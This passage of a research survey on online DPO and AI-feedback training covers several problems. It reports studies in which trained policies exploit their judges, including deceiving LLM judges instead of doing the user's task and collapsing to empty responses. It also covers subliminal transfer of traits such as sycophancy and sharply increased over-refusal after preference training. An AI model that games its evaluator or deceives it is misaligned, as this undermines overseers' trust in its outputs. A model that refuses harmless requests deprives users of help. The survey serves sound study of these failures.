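A newer study found less difference between policies in human ratings than in model ratings. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on its own fresh responses, so the training was on-policy. The reward combined a judge's overall score, its scores on a checklist written for each prompt, and automatic checks of requirements such as word counts. The training used these scores for single responses instead of preference pairs.

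Three non-experts recruited inside the organisation compared the trained policy's responses with the starting policy's on 150 chat and writing prompts, without knowing which policy had written which response. Four language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, compared the same responses.

| Evaluators | Trained policy better | Tie | Starting policy better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | 50.7% | 40.7% | 8.7% |
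| Majority of four models | 63.3% | 23.3% | 13.3% |

People and models agreed that training had helped. Excluding ties, the trained policy won 85% of the people's verdicts (95% interval 77% to 91%) and 83% of the models'. People declared far more ties than the models did, even though a model's verdict also counted as a tie if swapping the order of the responses changed it.

Every model evaluator preferred the trained policy more often than any human rater did. The highest rate among the people was 54.7% of prompts, and the lowest among the models was 56.7%. Win rates judged by a model can therefore overstate how noticeable an improvement is to users.

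The models might also have favoured the trained policy because they share the training judge's preferences. That judge was a Qwen model, and the Qwen evaluator gave the trained policy its highest win rate, but GPT-5.5 preferred it on only three fewer prompts. Weng and colleagues treat the evaluation as a small check. It compares the policy only with its starting point, so it can't show whether on-policy training worked better than offline training would have.

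### Tutoring

Two studies of tutoring used people to check the automatic evaluators, then relied on those evaluators for their main comparisons of policies.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Programming Feedback* (2025), Koutcheme, Dainese and Hellas applied a version of OAIF to models with 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. The models had to explain a bug in a beginner's Python program and give a hint without revealing the solution. GPT-4o-mini scored two fresh responses separately on seven criteria, and the one with the higher total became the chosen response. For comparison, the researchers ran offline DPO on feedback written by GPT-4o-mini and three mid-sized models.

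A panel of three language models then evaluated the policies on 693 incorrect programs, and a response met a criterion only if all three agreed that it did. Offline DPO led by 5 to 6 percentage points on explanation accuracy after training on one semester's programs, but after a second semester's programs, online DPO led by 1 point with the smaller model and 5 with the larger.

To check the panel, one author annotated 40 responses and judged only 8 of the explanations accurate. The panel's reported precision and recall imply that it accepted 13 explanations and that the author agreed with 7 of them, so nearly half of those it accepted were wrong in the author's judgment.

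These responses probably came from unusually hard cases, since the panel accepted a much larger share of explanations in the full test. Even so, errors on this scale make a lead of a few points hard to trust, unless they affect both policies equally. The 40 annotations are too few to show which policy is better, since they include only 10 responses for each stage or method of training.

In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained small models to adapt their style to a user's preferences, such as for direct explanations or for questions. They used on-policy distillation guided by written feedback, not preference labels. In their main comparisons, GPT-6 Luna preferred their method to the alternative training methods 54% to 60% of the time on single requests.

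Three people labelled 50 pairs of responses, and Shen and colleagues chose the prompt with which GPT-6 Luna's preferences most often matched the majority's. Fifty pairs are enough to reject a bad prompt, but too few to measure agreement precisely. For example, 80% agreement would have a 95% interval of 67% to 89%. Choosing the best prompt on the same 50 pairs also tends to overstate its agreement.

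People also helped choose the prompt for the simulated students in the tutoring conversations by judging whether 50 of the students' replies fitted the assigned preference. A language model then judged how satisfied the simulated students were. Shen and colleagues point out that this satisfaction isn't evidence that real students would learn more.

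## How a policy learns to exploit its judge

Every judge overrates some responses. Training makes highly rated responses more common whether or not they deserve the rating. This can lead to over-optimisation, where the judge's scores keep rising while the policy's responses get worse by an independent standard.

Fresh sampling can both limit this problem and worsen it. It lets the judge reject bad responses that the policy has begun to write. But if the judge overrates those responses, each update makes them more common in later batches, where the judge can reward them again. Training then moves the policy toward whatever its particular judge rewards.

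Guo and colleagues present OAIF as a way to reduce over-optimisation, because online DPO's win rate on summaries kept rising after offline DPO's had fallen. But those win rates came from Gemini Pro and PaLM 2 Large, and people rated only selected checkpoints, so the results can't rule out flaws that both models fail to detect.

### Which flaws a policy finds

A flaw in the judge does no harm until the policy writes something that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems with GRPO, using judges that marked each answer right or wrong. Before this training, they taught the policy to produce 14 kinds of worthless answer at different low rates, and measured how often each judge accepted each kind.

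They then multiplied the two rates. In all 12 of the main runs in which the policy exploited its judge, the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest product. The flaw that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of the 12. Doubling the product roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began. Without the deliberate teaching, the policy exploited nothing within 300 steps. Only 19 of about 175,000 responses from the original policy contained any of the 14 patterns.

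OAIF's judge compares responses instead of scoring them individually, so a flaw spreads if flawed responses beat ordinary ones more than half the time. Rare flaws can matter in a long training run. At the original batch size, the policy generates 256 responses per step, so a flaw in one response per thousand would appear about once every four steps, or roughly 500 times in 2,000 steps, even if training never made it more common.

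### Longer answers and invented replies

Length is probably the easiest bias to exploit, because two samples almost always differ in length, so every batch provides evidence of whether the judge favours longer responses. If the judge prefers the longer response 55% of the time for no good reason, a batch of 128 pairs contains about 13 more labels favouring the longer response than the shorter one. OAIF's policies wrote significantly longer responses than policies trained with the other methods, though they also scored higher at equal length.

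A judge can also be biased toward shorter responses. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, Qian (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to write less formulaic Chinese, using DPO on a fixed set of pairs of its own responses labelled by a larger model. This judge preferred the shorter response in 68% of the pairs on which it was consistent. After training on 240 pairs, the median response shrank from 237 characters to 75, although the prompts asked for about 300.

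Balancing the lengths didn't fully solve this. Qian trained another model only on pairs of responses whose lengths differed by at most 30 characters, and its median response was still only 121 characters. Qian's explanation is that a colloquial style tends to be brief, so rewarding the style also rewards brevity.

It is less clear why the OAIF policy described earlier wrote the user's next message. An invented thank-you may have made a response look more helpful to the judge. The policy could also have learned the habit in earlier training, which the judge's choices then did not discourage. Either way, adding one line to the judge's prompt stopped it.

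Guo and colleagues left that line out of their evaluation prompt. Gemini Pro therefore had no explicit instruction to penalise invented messages, and the problem might not have shown up in the win rates from its judgments.

### Collapse during online DPO

Oh and colleagues observed much worse over-optimisation in online DPO itself. The table shows their harmlessness results for randomly chosen pairs. The number before each slash is the win rate against the SFT baseline, and the number after it is the change in average benchmark accuracy, in percentage points. The win rates come from the same judge used in training.

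| Judge | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, a weak reward model | 73.7% / −11.5 | 97.9% / −5.3 | 78.9% / −12.4 |
| Beaver, a safety reward model | 86.3% / −1.3 | 60.2% / 0.0 | 54.9% / −9.6 |
| Skywork, a strong reward model | 77.1% / +0.2 | 60.9% / +1.2 | 73.6% / +0.3 |
| GPT-5-mini, a prompted judge | 85.5% / +0.1 | 85.1% / +0.5 | 68.5% / +0.3 |

The largest losses varied greatly between random seeds, with some runs collapsing and others not. But Qwen3-1.7B with the DeBERTa judge lost accuracy fairly consistently while winning 98% of its comparisons.

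In one run with Gemma-2B and the Beaver judge, the average response shrank from 206 characters to 97 after 100 steps and to 4 after 300. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%. The judge may have accepted empty responses because it is hard to call them harmful. Guo and colleagues' harmlessness prompt reduces this risk by asking for a response that is helpful as well as harmless, although it prioritizes harmlessness.

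Accuracy barely changed with the stronger judges. This is encouraging for OAIF, especially the GPT-5-mini result. But the runs lasted only 625 steps and used at most 40,000 pairs, and multiple-choice benchmarks wouldn't detect whether a policy had learned to produce flattering or misleading responses.

### Policies that deceived their judges

Liu and colleagues ran the most thorough test of how policies exploit language model judges. They used the verdicts of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as the standard. They had it score about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, then trained smaller Qwen3 judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on those scores. Some judges gave a score immediately. Others, with up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the standard judge's written reasoning and were then trained with reinforcement learning.

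The policies were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, all already trained to follow instructions. They trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps on prompts the judges had not seen. Both the training judge and the standard judge then scored the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge learned to exploit it. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the standard judge eventually fell. With larger judges, the standard judge's scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

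Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges seemed to succeed. Their scores from the standard judge rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues inspected about 100 responses from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge. In all of them, the policy wrote text that misled the judge about what a good answer would be, instead of doing what the user asked.

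The deception also worked on Arena-Hard, a benchmark with different prompts and a different judge, GPT-4.1. On creative writing, the policy scored 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2% and just below OpenAI o3's 92.4%. The two Qwen policies scored much lower on the benchmark, so the result may depend on the starting model.

The table shows how closely several judges agreed with the standard judge before policy training (Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 means perfect agreement) and what happened when policies trained with them.

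| Judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from the standard judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Eventually fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | Eventually fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitating the standard judge | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |
| 8B, brief reasoning (about 43 tokens) | 79.9 | Worse exploitation than with medium reasoning |
| 8B, medium reasoning (about 200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better, but below full reasoning on average |
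| 4B, full reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, full reasoning (about 982 tokens) | 89.3 | High |

A judge's agreement on fixed responses poorly predicted what happened in training. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but policies still exploited it. The 4B judge with full reasoning had lower agreement, but policies trained with it received high scores from the standard judge.

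Imitating the standard judge's reasoning may also have given the smaller judges some of its weaknesses. A trick that worked on a smaller judge would then be more likely to work on the standard judge too. This could explain why reasoning judges trained without imitation didn't produce the same high scores. If so, the full reasoning judges' apparent advantage is partly that they help policies find flaws in the standard judge. No humans rated these policies, so their real quality at each stage is unknown.

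### What carries over to online DPO

The result that matters most for OAIF comes from a smaller experiment, in which asking judges for pairwise comparisons instead of scores didn't remove the problem. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge compared the Llama policy's responses within each GRPO group. The resulting policy scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts and 86.2% on its hard prompts, again by deceiving the judge. When a non-reasoning judge made the comparisons, the policy's scores from the standard judge fell.

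The basic mechanism should be the same in online DPO, whose updates closely resemble GRPO's. A policy can learn to deceive its judge without understanding it, as long as the policy sometimes produces a trick that the judge rewards.

Several differences in training could change how soon a policy learns to exploit its judge. Liu and colleagues used groups of eight responses and, by default, no KL penalty. Their batch size was 1,024, and a policy had generated at least 700,000 responses before its scores began to rise quickly. An OAIF policy generates 512,000 responses in 2,000 steps and about 3 million in 12,000 steps, so a short run may end before such a strategy becomes common.

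OAIF also uses a judge with no special training. Liu and colleagues tested such a judge, an ordinary Qwen3-4B reasoning model. It soon gave the policies much higher scores, but their scores from the standard judge improved only slightly. The Qwen3-4B judge was no larger than the policies, so this result is weak evidence about OAIF with a much larger judge.

No one has tested whether online DPO would discover the same kind of deception against a large prompted judge. The deception worked on gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so size alone isn't enough protection. But the policy had learned it from smaller judges, which may have been easier to fool while the deception was still crude.

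### Self-preference and preference leakage

A policy can also learn its judge's biases without exploiting any obvious error. One such bias is self-preference, the tendency of language models to rate their own writing highly. In OAIF, the policy writes both responses, so the judge can't favour its own, but it may still favour the one that is more like its own writing. Over many updates, that would shift the policy towards the judge's style.

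Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured a related bias in evaluation. They trained small models on data from three large ones, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, then had the large models judge the small ones. Their leakage score measures how much each large model favours the student trained on its data. For two evenly matched students, a score of 20% means that each student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does.

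For Mistral-7B students, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% when the students had learned from the large models' written answers. It was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so the bias doesn't affect every pair of models. It shrank as the evaluator became less closely related to the model that supplied the training data:

| Relationship between data source and evaluator | Leakage score |
|---|---|
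| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data source fine-tuned on the evaluator's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Li and colleagues also trained students with DPO, using the large models only to choose between pairs of responses. This is the closest case to OAIF. The leakage score was 5.2%, which means that two equally good students would each win about 53% of comparisons under their own judge and 47% under the other. Labels seem to pass on much less of a model's style than its written answers do. But this was a single round of offline training, and OAIF might pass on more because it repeatedly applies the same judge's preferences to new responses.

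Li and colleagues found that the smallest students in each model family they tested, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, had the highest leakage scores. They suggest that small models mostly pick up repeated surface features such as format. Rewriting the responses to remove their style roughly halved the score for GPT-4o and Gemini, from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could barely recognise their students' writing, so asking a judge whether it is biased towards a response probably wouldn't help.

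Guo and colleagues trained with PaLM 2 and evaluated with Gemini Pro, two models from the same company, so some leakage may have affected OAIF's results. But the human ratings show that it can't account for the whole improvement.

### Hidden traits in preference labels

Labels can also carry traits unrelated to the responses. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral Qwen 2.5 7B model write sequences of numbers. The judge was a copy of the same model with an instruction to love a particular animal, such as cats. For each prompt, they used the sequence whose probability the instruction raised most as the chosen response for DPO, and the one whose probability it raised least as the rejected response.

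The trained model became more likely to name that animal as its favourite, although the training data contained only numbers. When Magistrali and colleagues swapped the labels, the preference moved the other way. In some cases, a second round of sampling and training strengthened the effect, which matters for a method that samples at every update.

Their procedure, though, isolates the judge's trait by subtracting the score the same model gives without the instruction. An ordinary judge's labels would mix the trait with its other preferences. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, removed this subtraction and used GRPO to train models with 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. The reward was the probability the judge gave to each list of numbers or invented words.

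Seventeen of 46 valid experiments showed a detectable transfer, but the effects were small. A typical effect changed the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%, and the animal the model named rarely changed. In further experiments, a judge's preference for rude or harsh answers also sometimes transferred to the policy's answers.

Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family, or when it had 8 billion parameters, even if it came from the policy's own family. This is fairly reassuring for OAIF with a large judge, but less so for a model that judges itself. Neither study trained mainly on a judge's comparisons of responses, so the risk in ordinary OAIF is unknown.

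Traits can pass between different models if someone selects the data for that purpose. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) builds on a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that picks seemingly unrelated pairs from a public preference dataset. Several student models became more sycophantic or misaligned after DPO on the selected pairs than after DPO on random pairs. The paper also describes a way to detect such traits by searching for an instruction that best explains the labels. OAIF discards its pairs after each update, so a developer would have to save them to run this check.

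### Better instructions and penalties

Rewriting the judge's prompt works when the flaw is easy to name and the judge can recognise it, as with the invented user messages. Liu and colleagues' prompts already told the judge to give very low scores to responses written to manipulate it. After finding deception, Liu and colleagues revised the standard judge's prompt several times to target it, but the judge still failed to detect it. Rubrics written by the standard judge didn't prevent exploitation either.

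Blocking one flaw may only lead the policy to exploit another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs, using a fixed rule to block one pattern, and in each the policy exploited a different pattern. They had taught the policy all of these patterns beforehand, so an ordinary policy might take longer to find another one to exploit.

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but doesn't ensure that it moves in a good direction. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge, and the policy exploited the judge every time. They note that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) also found no measurable benefit from the penalty in an earlier study of reward models.

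The RLHF objective suggests why a KL penalty might not stop a policy from exploiting its judge. Suppose a trick appears in one in a million of the reference model's responses. A policy that uses it every time has a KL divergence of at least ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, from the reference model. With β = 0.1, the penalty for that minimum divergence is about 1.4 points of reward, so the trick is worth using if it raises the score by 2 on a scale from 0 to 9. GRPO rescales its rewards, so the exact trade-off in Liu and colleagues' runs would differ. The reference model in the DPO loss didn't prevent collapse in Oh and colleagues' runs either.

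Qian added a different restraint to DPO: an ordinary supervised loss on the chosen responses. With a weight of 0.1, the median length rose from 75 characters to 156. This recovered about half of the lost length, but the responses were still a third shorter than the starting model's. The judge preferred this version to the starting model 77% of the time, but it did no better with the judge than a model trained on only 89 pairs without the extra loss. A weight of 0.3 brought the length to 173 but lost much of the improvement in style.

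### More judges and calibration

Using several judges should help if they make different mistakes. Suppose two judges each accept a flawed response 10% of the time, independently, and training rewards only responses that both accept. The flaw then earns a reward one tenth as often as with one judge. Lyu and colleagues' relationship between reward and timing implies that exploitation would start about ten times later. But judges often share weaknesses. For example, the same deception worked on both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. Liu and colleagues propose combining judges or prompts but didn't test this.

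A separate judge for evaluation has the same limit. It can catch a policy that has learned to exploit the training judge's quirks, and is clearly better than using the training judge for evaluation too. But it can't be the only safeguard, because a policy may learn something that fools both judges.

Calibrating a judge means comparing its verdicts with human labels and adjusting it where the two disagree. Li and colleagues tested this on human-labelled pairs that included responses from models related to the judge, GPT-4. The judge's excess of errors in favour of related models was 17.8 points. Calibrating its outputs on a separate set of examples reduced this to 7.3, while asking it to reason first reduced it only to 15.6. Modifying the prompt and paraphrasing the responses each increased it slightly.

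However, a small calibration set can make a judge seem more reliable than it is. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge prompt agreed with human labels on 80% of the 15 examples used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. These figures imply that it agreed on 16 of the other 39 examples, or 41%.

Before using the judge to label data, Qian tested it on 16 pairs with known right answers, and it got all 16 right. It still had the length preference that ruined the next policy. Such a test shows that a judge can detect what the developer cares about, but not that it ignores everything else. Qian also hasn't confirmed that the judge's preferences match people's, and the final win rates come from only 24 pairs.

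### Stopping early and reading the outputs

Early stopping works if some independent measure falls when the policy starts to exploit its judge. Simple measures can be enough. In Oh and colleagues' run with Gemma-2B, the average response length had halved by step 100, long before all the responses became empty. Qian set limits on length and style in advance and used them to reject three of five trained models before any blind evaluation.

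Deception is hard to catch when it also raises the independent score. In Liu and colleagues' runs with full reasoning judges, the standard judge gave its highest scores when the policy was cheating, so a developer who chose the checkpoint with the best score would have chosen a deceptive one.

Reading a sample of responses would have caught the problem immediately. If a problem affects 5% of responses, a reader needs 59 randomly chosen ones to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it affects 1%, the reader needs 299. Reading them takes very little work compared with training, and is probably most useful when scores suddenly start rising faster.

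Spot checks are much worse at catching subtle changes. A reader may not notice that answers have become 10% longer or slightly more like the judge's own style, and could never see a hidden trait in a list of numbers. Blind comparisons by people can detect changes in length or style if they are large enough, but Qian calculates that reliably detecting a 60% preference takes about 300 pairs.

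## Use in released models

In 2026, the Swiss AI Initiative released Apertus 1.5, a pair of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre lead the project. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the online DPO training of both models, including the experiments that went badly.

### The Apertus recipe

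Before preference training, both models went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. For online DPO, Xu and colleagues took 242,688 prompts from Dolci-Instruct-DPO, a public preference dataset, and discarded the dataset's responses and labels. The 8B model wrote 12 responses to each prompt. Qwen3.6-27B, an off-the-shelf model, rated each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The highest-rated response became the chosen one and the lowest-rated the rejected one. The 70B model wrote eight responses per prompt because generation takes more compute at that size.

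| | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses per prompt | 12 | 8 |
| Prompts per update | 256 | 512 |
| Updates | 948 | 474 |
| Responses generated | 2.9 million | 1.9 million |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Nodes for the policy | 16 | 128 |
| Nodes for the judge | 8 | 16 |

The original OAIF judge compared two random responses. Scoring 12 responses separately takes 12 readings, while comparing every pair in both orders would take 132. Picking the best and worst also gives a clearer contrast. If quality is normally distributed and the judge ranks the responses correctly, the best and worst of 12 are on average 3.3 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.1 for two random responses.

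Each run finished in under 12 hours. With four GPUs per node, the 8B run used at most about 1,150 GPU-hours and the 70B run at most about 6,900, or roughly half a percent of what each model's continued pretraining used. The judge used a third of the hardware in the 8B run and a ninth in the 70B run, where it was much smaller than the policy.

### Instruction following in the 8B model

Xu and colleagues started several runs from one SFT checkpoint of the 8B model to isolate the effect of preference training. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Multi-IF does the same over several turns and in eight languages.

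| Training after SFT | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2% | 74.0% |
| Offline DPO | 80.0% | 77.2% |
| Online DPO | 86.1% | 81.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.8% | 83.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, then online DPO | 89.6% | 84.5% |

Online DPO matched reinforcement learning on IFEval, even though its labels came only from a judge model's ratings of helpfulness, while the reinforcement learning rewards came from programs that check whether responses follow this kind of instruction. About 15% of the prompts came from datasets of precise instructions, so the judge labeled many relevant cases. A program also scores IFEval, so the gain can't come from an evaluator that shares the judge's preferences.

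The comparison of efficiency was not fair, though, because online DPO generated about 1.9 million responses (eight per prompt), while the reinforcement learning run generated roughly one million and also had to cover mathematics, code and other tasks.

The six-point difference on IFEval can't be attributed to the freshness of the responses alone, because offline DPO used responses from 24 other models, a different judge and a version of the loss that corrects for length. A prompted language model labelled both sets of responses, though, so the comparison is still close to the one that earlier studies lacked.

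### Offline, online and combined training

The gap between offline and online DPO was much smaller on broader tests. Xu and colleagues compared four versions of preference training, starting from an intermediate 8B checkpoint. They used the development benchmarks to guide their choices and held out six others.

| Training | Development average | Held-out average |
|---|---|---|
| SFT baseline | 51.4% | 49.3% |
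| Offline DPO | 54.0% | 50.8% |
| Online DPO | 54.6% | 52.0% |
| Offline, then online DPO | 55.4% | 53.5% |
| Offline and online pairs in each batch | 55.5% | 53.8% |

Both combinations beat online DPO alone, which fits the earlier evidence that other models' responses can help a policy when used before or alongside its own. But when Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on four final SFT checkpoints, online DPO matched the mixture, so they used online DPO alone for the released 8B model.

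Offline DPO benefited from far more tuning than online DPO. Xu and colleagues tried more than 80 combinations of settings for offline DPO on the older Apertus 1.0 8B, but only three learning rates for online DPO.

Those three runs also had a bug that made the program sample responses from the initial policy instead of the current one. The same bug affected the learning-rate sweep for offline training followed by online training. Xu and colleagues fixed the bug afterwards but kept the learning rate that had worked best with responses from the initial policy.

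Because of the bug, these runs trained the policy on fresh labels for its own increasingly old responses. The best run gained 4.4 points over the SFT baseline, compared with 3.7 for offline DPO from the same checkpoint. There was no matching run with the bug fixed, so the result doesn't show how much sampling from the current policy would have added.

### The gains in the released models

In the final 8B model, online DPO raised the average over 37 development benchmarks from 49.3% to 54.8%. The held-out average rose less, from 50.2% to 52.6%. For the 70B model, the whole preference stage raised the development average from 55.3% to 61.2%, but the held-out average only from 55.7% to 56.4%. Some of the gap between development and held-out gains is expected, because the held-out set contains no chat or safety tests, where preference training would probably help most.

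A few benchmarks account for much of the 8B gain. Reinforcement learning had cut the score on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, from 50.8% to 27.6%, and online DPO then raised it to 75.5%. That increase accounts for 1.3 of the 5.5 points gained. The test compares the probabilities that the model gives to the answer options, so the increase may reflect a change in those probabilities more than better common sense. AGIEval, an exam benchmark, accounts for about 70% of the held-out gain.

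The 8B model's average response shrank slightly during online DPO, from 359 to 338 tokens, so longer answers don't explain its results. The share of degenerate, repetitive outputs also fell, from 1.7% to 0.6%. The judge's instructions discouraged wordiness and repetition, which may have helped.

### Why the 70B model needed offline training first

The 8B settings didn't work on the older Apertus 1.0 70B, where they cut the average response from 280 tokens to 160. The coding score fell from 60.5% to 44.3% and the mathematics score from 27.2% to 20.7%. The overall average still rose by 1.3 points, so a developer who checked only the average could have missed these losses. Lowering the learning rate to 2 × 10⁻⁶ and raising β to 0.25 or 0.35 avoided the problem and improved the average by 2.6 to 2.8 points.

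Another problem with Apertus 1.5 70B was that reinforcement learning had already shortened its responses from 367 tokens to 253. Xu and colleagues compared three ways to continue from that point.

| | Start | Offline DPO | Online DPO | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 54.0% | 56.1% | 55.5% | 55.6% |
| Chat | 19.5% | 39.5% | 24.2% | 24.4% |
| Instruction following | 88.5% | 84.1% | 88.5% | 88.6% |
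| Knowledge | 59.4% | 56.4% | 61.7% | 61.7% |
| Average response, in tokens | 253 | 501 | 231 | 242 |
| Degenerate outputs | 10.6% | 10.6% | 2.2% | 1.1% |

In online DPO, the chosen response is always one that the policy generated, so if all of its responses are short, the chosen one is short too. The offline pairs came from other models and could train the policy to write longer responses.

Offline DPO's higher average depends on the three chat benchmarks, which language models judged. If these benchmarks had the same weight as in the final 37-benchmark suite, they contributed about 1.2 points to the average in offline DPO's favor, twice its overall lead. Online DPO did better on knowledge and instruction following. Online DPO also used the 8B learning rate and β, which had failed on Apertus 1.0 70B, so the comparison probably understates how well it could do at this size.

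Xu and colleagues ran offline DPO and then online DPO, at half the learning rate used for the 8B model. The released model's responses remained longer, averaging 495 tokens. Degenerate outputs fell from 10.6% after offline DPO alone to 3.3% in the released model, so the online stage probably caused the drop.

### Tests of the judge

For the offline pairs, Qwen3-235B had rated every response on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. Using all four criteria online would have taken four times as many judge calls, so Xu and colleagues checked whether one criterion was enough.

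An easy prompt or a strong model raises all four scores together, which would have inflated the raw correlations. So they adjusted each score by subtracting the prompt's and the model's averages on that criterion and adding back the criterion's overall average. Across responses from 30 models to about 61,000 prompts, correlations between the adjusted scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.75. They call it safe to use one criterion, but a correlation of 0.7 means that one score accounts for only about half the variation in another, so the criteria measure partly different things.

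The choice of criterion made little difference to accuracy on three public tests of judges. Helpfulness averaged 77.6% and truthfulness 77.8%. Xu and colleagues chose helpfulness because truthfulness had the lowest average correlation with the other criteria.

They then compared judge models on the same tests, using helpfulness alone:

| Judge | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
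| Qwen3-235B | 77.5% | 76.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 79.1% | 65.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 84.0% | 76.5% | 83.3% |

The newer 27B model matched or beat the 235B model on every average, and it fits on one node instead of four. The 235B model uses only 22 billion of its parameters for each token, so the difference in size is smaller than it sounds. The 27B model's largest gain on RM-Bench, from 67.9% to 80.9%, came on the hard questions, which test whether a judge prefers good style to correct content. It was worse than the larger model at judging factuality and safety on RewardBench 2.

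The 27B judge's weakest category on RewardBench 2 was precise instruction following, where it picked the right response only 45.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Yet a policy trained with this judge improved by six points on IFEval. Perhaps the best and worst of many responses are easier to tell apart than the test's examples. Tests like RewardBench 2 measure a judge's accuracy on ready-made responses, and Xu and colleagues did not train separate policies with each judge or criterion.

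In the 8B model's final charter stage, the judge, Qwen3.6-27B, instead wrote advice on how a response could follow the charter better, and the policy learned from this advice through a form of self-distillation. Letting the policy criticise its own responses raised the charter win rate from 67.4% to 73.2%, but lowered mathematics performance by about 3%, so Xu and colleagues kept the separate judge.

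### Refusals and looser boxes

The most serious side effect was over-refusal. On a set of requests meant to be harmless but resemble harmful ones, the 8B model refused 7.6% before online DPO and 79.0% after it. The 70B model's rate rose from 24.7% to 67.6% over its two preference stages. Some of the requests deserve a refusal, so these rates overstate the problem, but the increases are still large.

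It is odd that training on a helpfulness score produced a model this reluctant to help, and Xu and colleagues don't establish the cause. About 11% of the prompts came from safety datasets, where a judge may well rate a refusal above a harmful answer, so the policy could have learned to refuse anything that looks alarming. Despite this caution, human-written jailbreak prompts succeeded against the released 8B model 31.5% of the time.

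Preference training, which used only text data, also made the models worse at drawing boxes around objects in images. They still found the objects, but the boxes were looser, and accuracy fell by about 17 points.

### Pairs labelled before training

Other open models use AI preferences without the online loop. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes a widely copied method for building the dataset in advance. For each prompt, four models drawn at random from a pool wrote responses, and GPT-4o rated them from 1 to 5 on the same four criteria that Apertus later used. Each pair consisted of the response with the highest average rating, labeled as chosen, and a random lower-rated response, labeled as rejected. The 8B model trained on 271,409 pairs and the 70B model on 334,302.

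Tülu 3's developers also generated 19,444 pairs in which one response came from their own SFT baseline and the other from another model. They call these pairs on-policy, although they don't meet the strict definition. Adding such pairs gave better results than using only other models' responses.

They also tested whether to collect more prompts or more pairs per prompt. Adding new prompts helped, but forming up to six pairs from the same four responses expanded a dataset from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs with no average gain. This suggests that relabelling or recombining old responses has little value, though reusing prompts may still help in online DPO, where the responses would be new each time.

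*Olmo 3* (2025), also from the Allen Institute for AI, changed the method for its reasoning models. Too few open models showed their reasoning to provide a varied pool, so the developers instead paired responses from models of deliberately different ability. For the ordinary instruction-following model, they combined such pairs with pairs labelled by a language model, and the two kinds complemented each other.

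### Does the gap matter more than quality?

Such pairs are based on the delta learning hypothesis. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that preference training can improve a model even when the chosen response is weak. Imitating a weak response would make a strong model worse, but DPO also trains the model away from the rejected response, so the effects of features the two responses share largely cancel out. If the chosen response has fewer mistakes than the rejected one, the update can still push the model towards making fewer mistakes.

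Nobody needs to judge such pairs individually. A developer can take every chosen response from a large model and every rejected one from a small model, and assume that the large model did better. Xu and colleagues cite the hypothesis in support of their best-against-worst rule. In their offline data, the chosen responses averaged 4.90 out of 5 and the rejected ones 1.13, which is close to the widest gap possible. (Their judge was also one of the 24 models and supplied 22% of the chosen responses, so they can't rule out self-preference.)

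The hypothesis also suggests why online DPO can work when the policy never writes an excellent response, since the training requires only a useful difference between two ordinary ones.

A wide gap between the strong and weak models doesn't guarantee a large gain. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on several datasets, each containing responses from only one strong and one weak model. The average gain over seven benchmarks was 0.55 points, compared with 3.18 for a mixed preference dataset. Using a stronger model for the chosen responses didn't reliably help either. With Qwen3-0.6B as the weak model, Gemma-2-2B gained 1.64 points when the strong model had 4B parameters and only 0.32 when it had 32B.

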